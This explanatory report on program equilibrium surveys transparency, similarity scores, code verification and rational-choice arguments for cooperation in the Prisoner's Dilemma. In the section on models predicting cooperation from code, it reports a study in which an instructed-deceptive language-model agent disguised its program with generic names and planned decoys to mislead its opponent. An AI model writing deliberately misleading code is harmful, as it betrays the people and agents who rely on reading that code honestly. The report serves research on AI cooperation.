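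For example, suppose each unit of behavioural distance divides the weight by three. A program facing DupocBot then assigns about 72 per cent of the weight to DupocBot, 8 per cent each to TitForTatBot, OBot and CupodBot, 3 per cent to DefectBot and less than 1 per cent to each of the rest. DupocBot would cooperate with DupocBot, TitForTatBot and CooperateBot, which together have just over 80 per cent. DupocBot therefore cooperates with a copy of itself at a caution level of 0.8 but defects at 0.9.

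Both families can be compared by their transparency level t, the share of the uncertainty about the opponent's identity that a single random draw from the belief would remove on average. Eight equally likely programs amount to 3 bits of uncertainty, so a draw at t = 0.48 removes about 1.4 bits on average.

Duclaux and colleagues varied the transparency level t from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01 at nine caution levels. At each point they calculated the equilibria and simulated populations in which programs with above-average payoffs become more common. With behavioural maps and a caution level of 0.8, every equilibrium at t = 0.47 leads to mutual defection. At t = 0.48, a fully cooperative equilibrium appears and every simulated population reaches it. The table gives the lowest t at which full cooperation is an equilibrium.

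| Caution level | Behavioural maps | Syntactic maps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| 0.6 | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| 0.7 | 0.44 | 0.37 |
| 0.8 | 0.48 | 0.57 |
| 0.9 | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

More cautious programs need more transparency, and programs that demand certainty need complete transparency. Mutual defection is an equilibrium at every level of transparency, but no simulated population ended there above these thresholds, while nearly all did below them. The exceptions occurred in a few narrow ranges of low behavioural transparency, where populations cycled without settling and both players cooperated about a fifth of the time.

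The thresholds reflect the design of these eight programs more than the amount of information cooperation requires. No two of the eight behave identically against every opponent, so at every level above 0 each produces a different belief. The programs receive the whole belief, not a single draw from it, so a program that knew which belief each opponent produces could identify its opponent exactly, even at t = 0.01. It could then act like CliqueBot and cooperate only when it receives the belief that a copy of itself produces. The programs in the experiment can't do this because they respond only to the total weight the belief places on acceptable opponents.

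The sharp thresholds also depend on an assumption about proof length. DupocBot's matches against DBot and EBot are undecided because each requires a short proof that a search fails, and the results above assume that no such proof exists. If one does, full cooperation is still an equilibrium at high transparency, but at the higher caution levels it is also an equilibrium in separate ranges of low transparency, so Duclaux and colleagues don't claim a single threshold. They also don't prove that more transparency always helps, since a more informative belief can change how programs behave.

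### A single number for similarity

Programs can cooperate with even less information. In *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023), each program sees only one number, which measures how different the two programs are.

In the main example, a player gets 4 for defecting against a cooperator, 3 for mutual cooperation, 1 for mutual defection and 0 for cooperating against a defector. Each player chooses a threshold, and their program cooperates if the number it receives is at most that threshold. The number is the distance between the two thresholds plus random noise, drawn uniformly between 0 and 1 and separately for each program. If both players choose a threshold of 1, both programs always cooperate.

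This is an equilibrium. If Row lowers the threshold to 1 − q, for a small q, the distance between the thresholds becomes q. Row's program then cooperates only if its noise is at most 1 − 2q, so Row defects with probability 2q and Column defects with probability q. Row gains 1 for each of its own defections and loses 3 for each of Column's, so its expected payoff changes by 2q − 3q = −q.

With a payoff of 5 for one-sided defection, the same thresholds are not an equilibrium. Defecting against a cooperator gains 2, and a small deviation changes Row's payoff by about 4q − 3q = q. For example, Row gets 3.125 by choosing a threshold of 0.75. The highest threshold that both players can share in equilibrium is 2/3. Each program then cooperates two-thirds of the time, and each player gets about 2.56.

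Cooperation also depends on the shape of the noise. Oesterheld and colleagues show that if the payoffs are 3, 2, 1 and 0 and the noise has a single peak, as in a bell curve, equilibrium thresholds are equal and no higher than the peak. If the noise is also symmetric, each program therefore cooperates at most half the time.

With a suitable measure of difference, however, a single number can support as many equilibrium outcomes as full source code. Oesterheld and colleagues prove a folk theorem: for any pair of strategies that gives both players more than their floor, some measure makes that pair an equilibrium outcome. The measure needs only two values, 0 if both players submitted the prescribed programs and 1 otherwise. The programs need to read very little because someone else makes CliqueBot's comparison and reports the result. Whoever computes the number must still know a great deal,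 and they suggest that a mediator who wants to enable cooperation could do it. Players might also get such a signal by observing that both programs come from the same code base.

The folk theorem allows lopsided outcomes, but more natural measures of similarity exclude many of them. Under these measures, two programs that play differently against each other can't be very similar. Under a few conditions, including that every program is at least as similar to its own copy as to any other program, there is only one Pareto-optimal equilibrium, and it gives both players the same payoff. Like the folk theorem for simulation without shared randomness, this result applies to the Prisoner's Dilemma when T is 4 but not when T is 5.

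### Language models that receive a similarity score

In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) gave nine language models a similarity score between 0 and 100 per cent before a single play of the Prisoner's Dilemma. They recorded ten decisions from each model at each score.

When the prompt didn't mention similarity, every model except the oldest, GPT-4o from 2024, defected almost every time. When the prompt gave a similarity score, six of the nine models went from always defecting at 0 per cent to always cooperating at 100 per cent, with most of the change coming before 80 per cent. GPT 5.4 mini defected at every level. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated most often at 80 per cent similarity, in seven cases out of ten, but never cooperated at 100 per cent.

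This cooperation rests on different reasoning from a program equilibrium. In the game of Oesterheld and colleagues, when Row changes its threshold, the number that Column's program receives also changes. But a model that has already received a score can't change that score or the other model's move by defecting, so mutual defection is still the only Nash equilibrium.

The models that cooperated often treated the score as the probability that the other would make the same choice. Kundu and colleagues turn this into a different notion of equilibrium, in which a player who considers deviating expects the other to deviate in the same way with probability b. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, switching from cooperation to outright defection gives an expected payoff of 5(1 − b) + b, which is no more than the 3 from cooperating if b ≥ 1/2. Switching to occasional defection gains 2 and loses an expected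 3b each time, so ruling it out requires b ≥ 2/3. These thresholds equal those for grim trigger and tit for tat, but δ there measured a real effect of today's move on later ones. Philosophers disagree about whether a correlation without such an effect is a reason to cooperate.

### Programs rewritten after seeing the last version

A player may see only an outdated version of the opponent's code. If the programs also could read only the previous version, a player could switch to DefectBot, collect the payoff of 5 once, and face retaliation only after the opponent had seen the change. The players would then be playing the ordinary repeated game, where a known last match rules out cooperation.

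Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner studied a milder form of delay. Two language-model agents played ten matches, each a ten-round Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. Before each match, each agent wrote a strategy in plain English and then turned it into a Python program. The agent could see the opponent's previous program and the history of play, but not the program the opponent was about to submit. However, the Python program received the opponent's current code when it ran, so the agent could still write a program that checked that code.

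All agents used the same model, Kimi K2, released in July 2025, but their instructions differed. One type was told only to maximise its score. The cooperative type was told to maximise its score without deceiving or exploiting its opponent, and the deceptive type could mislead its opponent, including through how its code looked. Each pairing ran ten times.

Every type of agent generally scored highest against cooperative agents. Deceptive and purely score-maximising agents exploited them only moderately, and deceptive agents didn't substantially outscore their opponents. GPT-4o, acting as a judge, classified the deceptive agents' programs as attempts at exploitation more often than the other types' programs. Cooperative agents mostly wrote defences against the opponent's last program and sometimes copied parts of it.

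Copying the opponent's last version doesn't reliably produce a match. The programs match if only Column copies and Row resubmits the same program, but if both copy, they swap programs, so two different versions of CliqueBot would keep defecting against each other.

The agents' programs made most use of the opponent's source code in the first match. In later matches the programs became simpler and mainly responded to the moves made so far, often as variants of tit for tat. The cooperation in these matches is therefore better evidence about reciprocity in a repeated game than about program equilibrium.

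Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then used the average scores to simulate how the shares of the three types would change if more successful types became more common. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a population of only cooperative agents and one of only deceptive agents were both stable. In a second game, where players collect coins on a grid and can take coins that count against the opponent, purely score-maximising agents displaced both other types. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner describe the stable populations as approximate program equilibria, but the simulation compares only three sets of instructions. In a program equilibrium, no player can gain by switching to any other program. Two tit-for-tat programs don't meet this condition in a ten-round match, because a player would score more by defecting in the last round.

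According to Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner, Hutter's earlier *Learning in two-player games between transparent opponents* (2020) showed that reinforcement learners, which improve by trial and error, did not converge to cooperative equilibria even when they could inspect each other. Oesterheld and colleagues found a similar result with agents that received a signal of how alike they were. When two randomly initialised policies took turns learning the best response to each other, they generally ended in mutual defection. They reached partial cooperation only after they were first trained to cooperate with copies of themselves and defect against random policies.

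Unlike Hutter's learners, language models have been trained on a large literature on tit for tat. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner acknowledge that this may have influenced the programs. The contrast with Hutter's learners therefore doesn't show that language models make better use of transparency.

### How well models predict cooperation from code

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also tested whether models understand the programs they read. They took 239 strategies for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma from a public Python library and asked twelve models whether each strategy would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates. The models date from 2024 and 2025, so the scores don't reflect what the best models of late 2026 can do.

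The most accurate model was o4-mini, from April 2025, with an accuracy of 87.6 per cent. It still scored 84.2 per cent after the researchers replaced all the names in the code with meaningless strings. Asking models to reason step by step helped considerably, raising Mistral Small's accuracy from 40.2 to 79.7 per cent. Strategies that involve chance were harder to predict.

Suppose Column's program cooperates when it predicts that Row will and defects otherwise, and its prediction is right with probability a, whichever move Row makes. Row expects 3a from cooperating and 5(1 − a) + a = 5 − 4a from defecting. Row therefore does at least as well by cooperating if a is at least 5/7, or about 71 per cent.

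The best models exceed that figure, but they were tested on how a strategy treats an unconditional cooperator, which is an easier question than how it would treat the reader's own program. The calculation also assumes that cooperative and uncooperative code are equally easy to read, but someone who intends to defect can write code that is easy to misread.

One deceptive agent in the coin game planned to disguise its program, which would predict the opponent's next move and choose the best reply. The written strategy called for innocuous function names, a decoy function that the program would never use, and comments describing the method as a slightly improved simple rule. The finished program had neither the decoy nor the comments, but it did hide the prediction behind generic names. The opponent's program could read the code that actually ran, so the deception could work only if it misunderstood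 that code.

### Whether the displayed code is the code that runs

A player could also show one program and run another. The program game excludes this by assuming that a computer runs exactly the programs the players submitted. If the players run programs on their own machines, Row can show CliqueBot and run DefectBot. Column's CliqueBot then finds a matching text and cooperates, and Row gets 5.

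Row can do this with any displayed text, so Row has undetectable deviations. The theorem of Duclaux and colleagues covers only players who don't choose their programs at random, but here the conclusion also holds for players who do. Whatever mixture of texts Row displays, running DefectBot behind them leaves Column's moves unchanged and raises Row's payoff. Mutual defection is therefore the only equilibrium outcome, even if Column cannot cheat.

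Column needs evidence about the program that runs, and each source of evidence requires some trust:

- **A referee.** Both players can submit their programs to a computer that neither controls. The referee doesn't have to judge anyone's conduct or impose penalties, but the players must trust it to run the right texts and carry out the resulting moves.
- **A cryptographic fingerprint.** Row can publish a short code computed from the program's text. Column can later check that the text hasn't changed, but not that Row's machine runs it.
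- **A signed report from the hardware.** Some processors can certify which program they have loaded. Column must then trust the manufacturer, and Row must be unable to replace the program's move with another before it takes effect.
- **Tests of behaviour.** Column can run Row's program on sample inputs. As Duclaux and colleagues point out, Row can still change what the program does on every other input without being noticed. Tests therefore deter defection only if the program can't distinguish them from the real match.

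An imperfect check can still deter substitution. Suppose it detects a substituted program with probability d before the players move, and Column defects whenever it does. Row gets 1 if caught and 5 otherwise, for an expected payoff of 5 − 4d, so Row gains nothing by substituting if d is at least 1/2. If the game is played only once, a check made afterward deters Row only if someone can still punish Row.

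Testing a program's behaviour has to be more reliable than checking which program is loaded, because a program that defects only rarely will usually pass the test. If Column observes one independent test run with probability d and defects if Row's program defects in it, then d must be at least 2/3, for the same reason that ε in ε-grounded FairBot can be at most 1/3.

Agents also need to check similarity scores. Kundu and colleagues found that cooperation hardly depended on which data a score came from, and that Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 responded even to random noise presented as a score. An opponent who could supply the score might therefore get such a model to cooperate and then defect against it.

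Accidental faults threaten cooperation much less than deliberate substitution does. Suppose both players submit CliqueBot and cannot tamper with what runs, but each machine has a probability f of failing and defecting. A player whose own machine works gets 3(1 − f) on average, while submitting any other program would bring at most 1, so cooperation remains an equilibrium as long as f is at most 2/3. When players can deliberately substitute programs, cooperation fails even if no one has ever cheated, because each player would gain by being the first.

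## Must rational agents reach a Pareto-efficient outcome?

Repetition, proof and simulation can each make mutual cooperation an equilibrium, but mutual defection remains an equilibrium beside it. Even so, it is natural to think that two rational players who could both have 3 would not settle for 1. Spelled out, the argument has five premises:

1. Some feasible outcome is better for both players than the one they would otherwise reach.
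2. Both players know this.
3. They can make agreements verifiable, so that each can check that the other will keep to them.
4. Bargaining costs little, and neither player hides information that matters to the agreement.
5. They can settle on one of the outcomes that are better for both.

Therefore, rational players do not stay at an inefficient outcome.

The conclusion can be a claim about individual choice, meaning that a rational player deciding alone makes the move that is part of an efficient outcome. It can also be a claim about groups, meaning that rational players who can make agreements will take any available joint gain. Or it can be a claim about design, meaning that someone who could choose what kind of agent to become or build would choose one that reaches efficient outcomes with others like it. A person can consistently accept some of these claims and reject others. For example,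 someone might defect in a single play against a stranger and still submit PrudentBot to a program game.

The fifth premise raises separate problems because players who agree to leave an inefficient outcome may disagree about which outcome should replace it. The other four premises can be tested without the fifth.

### A player who chooses alone

When the game is played once and the players cannot read each other's source code, the first two premises are true. Mutual cooperation is better for both players than mutual defection, and both can see this in the payoff table. Yet each does better by defecting, whatever the other does. The outcome (3, 3) is feasible only in the sense that some pair of moves produces it. Row cannot produce it alone, and if Column defects, Row gets 0 by cooperating and 1 by defecting.

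Knowing only Column's move doesn't help Row. If Row learned that Column would cooperate, Row would get 5 by defecting instead of 3 by cooperating. When game theorists say that the players have complete information, they mean that the players know the rules and the payoffs. One commenter on the forum post *Rational Agents Cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma* points out that chess is a game of complete information, although players don't explain their plans when they sacrifice a bishop.

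### The symmetry argument

Anatol Rapoport argued in the 1960s that two players who know each other to be rational should cooperate even in a single play. In Howard's account of the reasoning, quoted by Barasz and colleagues, Row and Column are both rational and face the same situation, so they will reach the same decision, just as two good students given the same sum get the same answer. If Row defects, each gets 1, and if Row cooperates, each gets 3, so Row should cooperate. Douglas Hofstadter later called this kind of reasoning "superrationality".

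The claim that both players will make the same move rules out one-sided defection but not mutual defection. The argument for cooperation therefore depends on its last step, in which Row treats Column's move as if it would change with Row's own.

To see what this step requires, let a be the probability that Column cooperates if Row cooperates, and b the probability that Column cooperates if Row defects. Row expects 3a from cooperating and 5b + (1 − b) = 1 + 4b from defecting, so cooperation is better when

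3a > 1 + 4b.

If two players are certain to make the same choice, then a = 1 and b = 0, so cooperating yields 3 and defecting yields 1. If their choices are independent, then a = b, and defecting is better whatever that shared value is.

Decision theorists disagree about what "if" means in these definitions. In evidential decision theory, a and b are conditional probabilities, so Row's choice counts as evidence about what a similar player will do. In causal decision theory, a and b describe what Row's choice would cause. Row's choice cannot affect Column's, so on this theory a = b even for identical twins, and Row should defect.

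David Lewis argued in 1979 that this dispute is the same as the one over Newcomb's problem. In that problem, a player can take a closed box alone or together with an open box that holds a thousand dollars. An accurate predictor has already put a million dollars in the closed box if it expected the player to take only that one. People who take one box usually leave richer. Causal decision theorists reply that the predictor rewards people for being disposed to choose badly, and that taking both boxes always brings a thousand dollars more because the contents are already fixed.

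Eliezer Yudkowsky and others have developed logical decision theories to justify cooperation between copies without treating one copy's choice as mere evidence of the other's. These theories regard a decision as the output of a mathematical function. Two copies of a program compute the same function, so if its output were different, both moves would be different. Choosing the output therefore means choosing between a payoff of 3 for mutual cooperation and 1 for mutual defection. The reasoning is clear for exact copies, but programs that are alike only in some respects require an account of how the second program's move would change if the first program's function had a different output. No such account is generally accepted.

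Two rational players aren't necessarily copies of each other. In the same forum discussion, a commenter imagines copying the other person's supposedly rational program and adding one line that makes it defect against the original. If neither program can read the other, the original cooperates because the two are similar and gets 0, while the altered copy gets 5. The programs would act identically in every other situation, so it is hard to call one rational and the other not. The person defending the post's title answered that the original would read the added line and defect. But then players cooperate because of what they read in each other's code, not because they are similar. The commenter said he wouldn't have objected to a title restricted to logical decision theorists who can see, trust and fully understand each other's source code.

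Ken Binmore raised a related objection in the 1980s. He argued that a rational player must be able to deal with opponents who reason differently and to exploit bad play. Otherwise the player is like a bridge expert who usually loses and explains that he played correctly and would have won if his opponents had too. Binmore suggested modelling players as programs that exchange their code before the game, though he still considered cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma irrational. PrudentBot meets much of his requirement, since it defects against CooperateBot and DefectBot and cooperates only after examining what its opponent does.

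### Choosing a disposition

David Gauthier's *Morals by Agreement* (1986) defends a claim about design by comparing two dispositions. Straightforward maximisers make the move with the highest payoff on each occasion, so they defect in every play. Constrained maximisers cooperate with people they expect to cooperate and defect against everyone else. If everyone's disposition were visible, constrained maximisers would get 3 with each other and 1 with straightforward maximisers, who would always get 1.

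People can read each other only imperfectly, and Gauthier's argument allows for this. Let r be the share of constrained maximisers in a population. Let p be the probability that two of them recognise each other and cooperate, and q the probability that one of them mistakes a straightforward maximiser for a cooperator and gets exploited. With the payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0, the average payoffs are

- 1 + 2rp − (1 − r)q for a constrained maximiser, and
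- 1 + 4rq for a straightforward maximiser.

Constrained maximisers do better than straightforward maximisers if p/q > 2 + (1 − r)/(2r), where p is the probability that they recognise each other, q is the probability that they are deceived, and r is their share of the population. Recognition has to be more than 2.5 times as likely as deception when they make up half the population, and more than 6.5 times as likely when they make up a tenth. Constrained maximisation is therefore the better disposition if enough people already have it and are good at telling who else does.

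Critics object that a disposition can be worth having even if acting on it is irrational. A person who has convinced others of their good intentions still gets 5 instead of 3 by defecting at the last moment. Gauthier replied that if it is rational to adopt a disposition, it is rational to act on it. Binmore doubted that people can bind themselves or detect each other's dispositions in the way the argument requires.

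Neither doubt arises in a program game, because a submitted program can't be changed at the last moment and the opponent reads it. FairBot is in effect a constrained maximiser with p = 1 and q = 0. In *Artificial Morality* (1992), Peter Danielson objected that Gauthier's constrained maximisers cooperate needlessly with people who would cooperate anyway, and FairBot has the same fault. Danielson's remedy was to exploit unconditional cooperators, as PrudentBot does.

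Program games also narrow the dispute between decision theories. Column's program reads Row's, so Row's choice of program has a causal effect on Column's move. A causal decision theorist who expects Column to submit FairBot therefore submits a program that cooperates with it, just as an evidential or logical decision theorist would. The theories still disagree about players who resemble each other but cannot respond to each other's choices.

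The third premise, that agreements are verifiable, makes this possible. Without it, players who promise to cooperate and then choose separately still face the original game. Barasz and colleagues ask whether their results imply that sufficiently intelligent and rational agents will cooperate in a single play, and answer "no, not yet". They point out that the results rely on an artificial assumption, a perfectly reliable exchange of source code, and that the computations might be too long to carry out. They consider governments and companies closer to their model than individual people, but do not think the results apply straightforwardly even to these institutions.

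### What bargaining costs

In 1960, Ronald Coase gave the classic argument for the claim about groups. Suppose a rancher could earn 2 by keeping an extra steer that would trample crops worth 3 to the neighbouring farmer. If the law makes the rancher pay for damage, the rancher won't keep the steer. If it doesn't, the farmer can pay the rancher 2.5 not to keep it, which leaves both better off than if the rancher kept it. When bargaining costs nothing, the parties reach the efficient result whichever of them the law favours, and the law affects only who pays.

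Coase's argument assumes that the parties will keep the bargain or that a court will make them, so it takes the third premise for granted. He also stressed that real bargaining is often expensive. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, moving from mutual defection to mutual cooperation raises each player's payoff by 2, so negotiating isn't worthwhile if the negotiation itself takes more than 2 from each of them.

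If reaching a better outcome would use up everything the players gain from it, it is debatable whether they have left any gain unclaimed. Guido Calabresi argued against Coase's followers in 1991 that if every obstacle to agreement counts as a transaction cost, whatever rational people do is efficient by definition. The efficiency argument makes a substantive claim only if "feasible" is defined without taking into account every obstacle that might stop the players from agreeing.

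### Information the players keep to themselves

Even free bargaining with enforceable agreements can fail if the players have private information. Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, study a seller who owns an object and a buyer who may want it. Each knows what the object is worth to them but not what it is worth to the other. The two values are statistically independent, and either could be the higher. Myerson and Satterthwaite prove that no arrangement can guarantee all of the following:

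- The players trade whenever the object is worth more to the buyer.
- Neither gains by misreporting their own value.
- Neither expects to lose by taking part.
- Nobody outside pays a subsidy.

Suppose the buyer's value v and the seller's value c are each equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. If the players trade exactly when v is greater than c, their joint gain averages 1/6.

A buyer with value v could claim a slightly lower value, v − ε. This buyer would trade in the same cases and on the same terms as a buyer who really has that value, but would gain ε more from each trade. The chance of trading is v − ε, the probability that the seller's value is lower. To keep the buyer honest, the arrangement must therefore give a buyer with value v at least ε(v − ε) more than one with value v − ε. Adding up these steps from 0 to v gives v²/2, which averages 1/6 over all buyers.

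The same reasoning applies to the seller, who can exaggerate what the object is worth and must also get at least 1/6 on average. For both players to be honest, they must together get at least 1/3, but trade creates only 1/6, so an outsider would have to supply the other 1/6.

Without a subsidy, the best the players can do is trade only when v exceeds c by at least 1/4, which produces about 84 per cent of the possible gain. If the object is worth 0.6 to the buyer and 0.5 to the seller, for example, they don't trade, although a price of 0.55 would have benefited both. Each is acting rationally, since players who always revealed their true values would lose more in other negotiations than they gained in this one. Figueroa (2026), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Multi-Asset Bilateral Trading*, concludes more generally that private information seriously hinders mutually beneficial agreements, and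 discusses negotiations over patents, labour contracts and international treaties.

The theorem has limits, and several of its assumptions matter:

- **The size of the gain is uncertain.** If the buyer's value always lay between 2 and 3 and the seller's between 0 and 1, a fixed price of 1.5 would always produce a trade.
- **The players weigh money in a simple way.** The theorem assumes that a player's payoff is the value of the object plus or minus the price. *Efficient Bilateral Trade* gives examples without this assumption in which efficient trade is possible.
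- **The players already know their own values.** If they could sign a binding agreement before learning them, efficient trade would be possible without a subsidy, because each would need to gain only on average.

An outsider could also fix the price. Segal-Halevi and Hassidim (2017), in *Truthful Bilateral Trade is Impossible even with Fixed Prices*, note that the impossibility then disappears if efficiency is weakened to require only the trades that benefit both players at that price. At a fixed price of 1/2, the players in the example would realise three-quarters of the possible gain. Segal-Halevi and Hassidim also show that the impossibility returns when the players trade several units or several kinds of goods.

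### Disclosing information conditionally

The buyer and seller fail to trade efficiently because they can lie. If they could prove what the object is worth to them, nobody would have to pay them to be honest. But revealing private information may give the opponent an advantage, so a player might prefer not to do it. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) solves this problem with programs that read the opponent's program before deciding whether to disclose information.

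Each player submits a program that has access to the player's private information. The program can prove this information to another program or withhold it, but can't misreport it. In the equilibrium that DiGiovanni and Clifton construct, each player submits a prescribed program, and these programs reveal all their information to each other and then play the agreed moves. If one player submits a different program, the others still share information among themselves, but they reveal nothing to the deviator and jointly punish it.

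DiGiovanni and Clifton prove that this makes every feasible payoff, including every efficient one, an equilibrium payoff as long as each player, knowing only their own information, expects at least what they would get under the worst punishment. For the buyer and seller, the programs could reveal v and c and trade at the midpoint whenever v is greater than c. Each player then averages 1/12, and every mutually beneficial trade takes place without a subsidy.

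DiGiovanni and Clifton's main example shows why disclosure has to be conditional. Two countries dispute a territory worth 1, and country 1 doesn't know whether country 2's army is strong or weak. They leave the other numbers open, so this report assumes that a strong army would win a war with probability 0.8 and a weak one with probability 0.4, that war reduces each side's payoff by 0.1, and that country 1 believes the army is strong with probability 1/4. Country 2's expected payoff from war is then 0.7 if its army is strong and 0.3 if it is weak.

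If country 1 offers 0.3 of the territory, a weak country 2 accepts and a strong one fights, which gives country 1 an expected payoff of 0.55. If it offers 0.7, country 2 accepts whether it is weak or strong, but country 1 keeps only 0.3. Country 1 therefore offers 0.3 and risks a war. If war breaks out, country 1 expects 0.1 and country 2 expects 0.7, although both would have preferred a division that gave them 0.25 and 0.75 respectively.

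If country 2 is strong, it could admit inspectors to prove it. However, the inspectors would also discover a weak point in its defences, which country 1 could then attack. Country 1 would offer no more than 0.7 once it knew how strong country 2's army was, and country 2 already expects 0.7 from war. Country 2 would gain nothing from the offer and lose from the attack, so it keeps the inspectors out.

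With conditional disclosure, country 2's program admits the inspectors only if country 1's program is committed to leaving the weak point alone and offering 0.75 to a strong opponent. If a weak country 2 still gets 0.3, country 1 expects about 0.59 instead of 0.55, a strong country 2 gets 0.75 instead of 0.7, and there is no war. According to DiGiovanni and Clifton, earlier proposals in which programs disclose unconditionally can sustain fewer outcomes, because players who carry out a punishment can be exploited.

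This repairs the fourth premise for players whose information can be verified, such as programs whose preferences are written in their code. It helps a human buyer less, because no document proves what a house is worth to them. DiGiovanni and Clifton describe their result as an upper bound on what agents could achieve with extreme transparency and reliable commitments. Like other folk theorems, it shows that efficient outcomes are possible equilibria but doesn't rule out other equilibria.

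### Why two DefectBots stay where they are

The program game for the Prisoner's Dilemma can satisfy the first four premises. Both players know all the payoffs, each program reads the other, and the players can talk for as long as they like before submitting. If both still submit DefectBot, neither can gain by changing only their own program. Column's DefectBot defects against every program, so Row gets at most 1 whatever Row submits.

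Reading the opponent's code therefore makes efficient outcomes stable once the players reach them, but it doesn't move players away from an inefficient one, because both have to change their strategies to do that. In 1959, Robert Aumann proposed a stricter concept, strong equilibrium, in which no group of players can all gain by changing their strategies together. Two FairBots are in a strong equilibrium, but two DefectBots aren't, because both players would gain by switching to FairBot.

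Requiring a strong equilibrium doesn't justify the claim about groups, though. With two players, a strong equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium where no other outcome is better for both, which is close to what the argument was supposed to prove. The requirement also rules out every outcome of the ordinary one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, because mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium and both players would gain by switching to cooperation together.

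### PrudentBot as a safer choice than DefectBot

A player who expects the opponent to submit DefectBot loses nothing by submitting PrudentBot instead of DefectBot. The table gives the payoff of the program in each row against the program in each column.

| | CooperateBot | DefectBot | FairBot | PrudentBot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **CooperateBot** | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| **DefectBot** | 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
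| **FairBot** | 3 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| **PrudentBot** | 5 | 1 | 3 | 3 |

PrudentBot gets the same payoff as DefectBot against CooperateBot and DefectBot, and 2 more against FairBot and PrudentBot. It therefore weakly dominates DefectBot, meaning it is never worse and sometimes better. It also weakly dominates CooperateBot and FairBot. If Row thinks Column will submit FairBot or PrudentBot with probability h > 0, PrudentBot's expected payoff is 2h higher than DefectBot's.

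Among these four programs, this gives a player acting alone a good reason to avoid mutual defection. The argument doesn't assume that the players think alike, and a causal decision theorist can accept it. Two DefectBots are in equilibrium only because each player is certain of what the other will submit. Reinhard Selten's trembling-hand perfection, which requires an equilibrium to survive a small chance of mistakes, rules out that equilibrium and leaves only the one with two PrudentBots.

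This argument fails if the players can also submit a program that cooperates when PA proves that its opponent defects against FairBot. Of the four programs in the table, only DefectBot defects against FairBot, so only DefectBot gets 5 against the new program, while PrudentBot gets 1. If h is again the chance of meeting FairBot or PrudentBot, and w is the chance of meeting the new program, PrudentBot gains 2h and loses 4w relative to DefectBot, so it is the better choice only if h is more than twice w.

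More generally, for any two modal agents that behave differently, some third agent cooperates with the first and defects against the second, so no program can dominate DefectBot once every modal agent is available. DefectBot also passes Selten's test again, because it alone of these five is a best reply to the new program. A player can still reasonably doubt that anyone would submit a program that rewards DefectBot, but the case for PrudentBot then depends on a judgement about opponents instead of on rationality alone.

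### Promises before the game

Players who can talk might tell each other that they will submit PrudentBot. Aumann doubted that such promises carry any information, and in 1990 he gave an example in which both players get 9 if they cooperate and 7 if they defect. If only one cooperates, that player gets 0 and the other gets 8. Mutual cooperation is efficient, and it is an equilibrium because a player who switched to defecting would get 8 instead of 9. But a cautious player who intends to defect wants the other to cooperate, to get 8 instead of 7. Such a player would also promise to cooperate, so the promise gives the other player no reason to believe it.

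Talk should help more in the program game than in Aumann's game. If Row intends to submit DefectBot, Row gets 1 whether Column submits DefectBot or PrudentBot, so Row gains nothing by convincing Column of a false promise. Column also risks nothing by believing the promise, since PrudentBot never cooperates with a defector. Talk still can't guarantee cooperation, because players who ignore each other's words can remain at mutual defection, where each is making a best reply.

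### Renegotiating a punishment

The claim that rational groups always leave inefficient outcomes is meant to explain cooperation, but in the repeated game, it could undermine cooperation if true. Grim trigger deters defection by threatening permanent mutual defection. Once a player has defected, that punishment gives each player 1 per round, and both would gain by returning to cooperation, which gives each 3. If rational players always make such improvements, they will forgive the defector, and a player who expects forgiveness has no reason not to defect.

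In the late 1980s, Joseph Farrell and Eric Maskin, among others, studied this problem by asking which equilibria survive if the players can renegotiate after every history. The solution for the Prisoner's Dilemma is a punishment that benefits the victim. After a defection, the defector has to cooperate for one round while the victim defects, and then both return to cooperation. If the defector refuses, the players repeat the punishment in the next round.

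At δ = 0.9, steady cooperation is worth 30. A player who defects and then submits to the punishment gets 5, then 0, then 3 in every later round, which is worth 29.3, so defecting is worse than cooperating. When the punishment is due, the victim refuses to renegotiate because carrying it out is worth 5 + 0.9 × 30 = 32, while forgiving at once is worth only 30. The defector accepts the punishment, which is worth 27, because defecting for another round before submitting would be worth only 1 + 0.9 × 27 = 25.3.

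This equilibrium works when δ is at least 2/3, compared with 1/2 for grim trigger. Every stage is efficient, including the punishment, so the players can never both gain by abandoning it. Rational players who always renegotiate can therefore still cooperate, but they need to be more patient and can't rely on threats that hurt both sides.

Programs that play only once avoid the problem. CliqueBot and PrudentBot punish an unsuitable opponent in the same play in which they meet it, so the players who submitted them cannot reconsider. The problem returns if the players see the result and can submit new programs for another match.

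### Which equilibrium a population reaches

Duclaux and colleagues simulated which programs spread when successful ones become more common, rather than asking what rational players should choose. They started with the eight programs from their experiments on partial transparency, made each one fully readable, and kept the payoffs of 3, 2, 0 and −1. Programs meet at random, and each program's share of the population grows at a rate proportional to its current share times the amount by which its payoff exceeds the average.

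The game has three groups of equilibria, counting those in which players choose their programs at random. Both players always cooperate in the first group and always defect in the second. The third group is a single equilibrium between these two, in which players choose at random among CooperateBot and two of the simulating programs, cooperate with each other 11 times out of 18, and receive an average payoff of 1.5. All 1,000 randomly chosen starting populations ended in full cooperation.

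DupocBot survived in every run, with a final share of 15 to 100 per cent of the population. In 955 runs, it shared the population with both CooperateBot and TitForTatBot, and all three cooperate with one another. As in a population of FairBots, DefectBots can spread once too many of the other programs are CooperateBots. To prevent this, DupocBots must make up at least a third of a population they share only with CooperateBots, but a ninth can be enough if there are also TitForTatBots.

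The result depends on which programs are available.

| Programs | Populations that reached full cooperation |
|---|---|
| Seven (without CupodBot) | 100% |
| Eight | 100% |
| Ten (with two "troll" programs) | 97.5% |
| Twelve (also with CIMCIC and its mirror image) | 100% |

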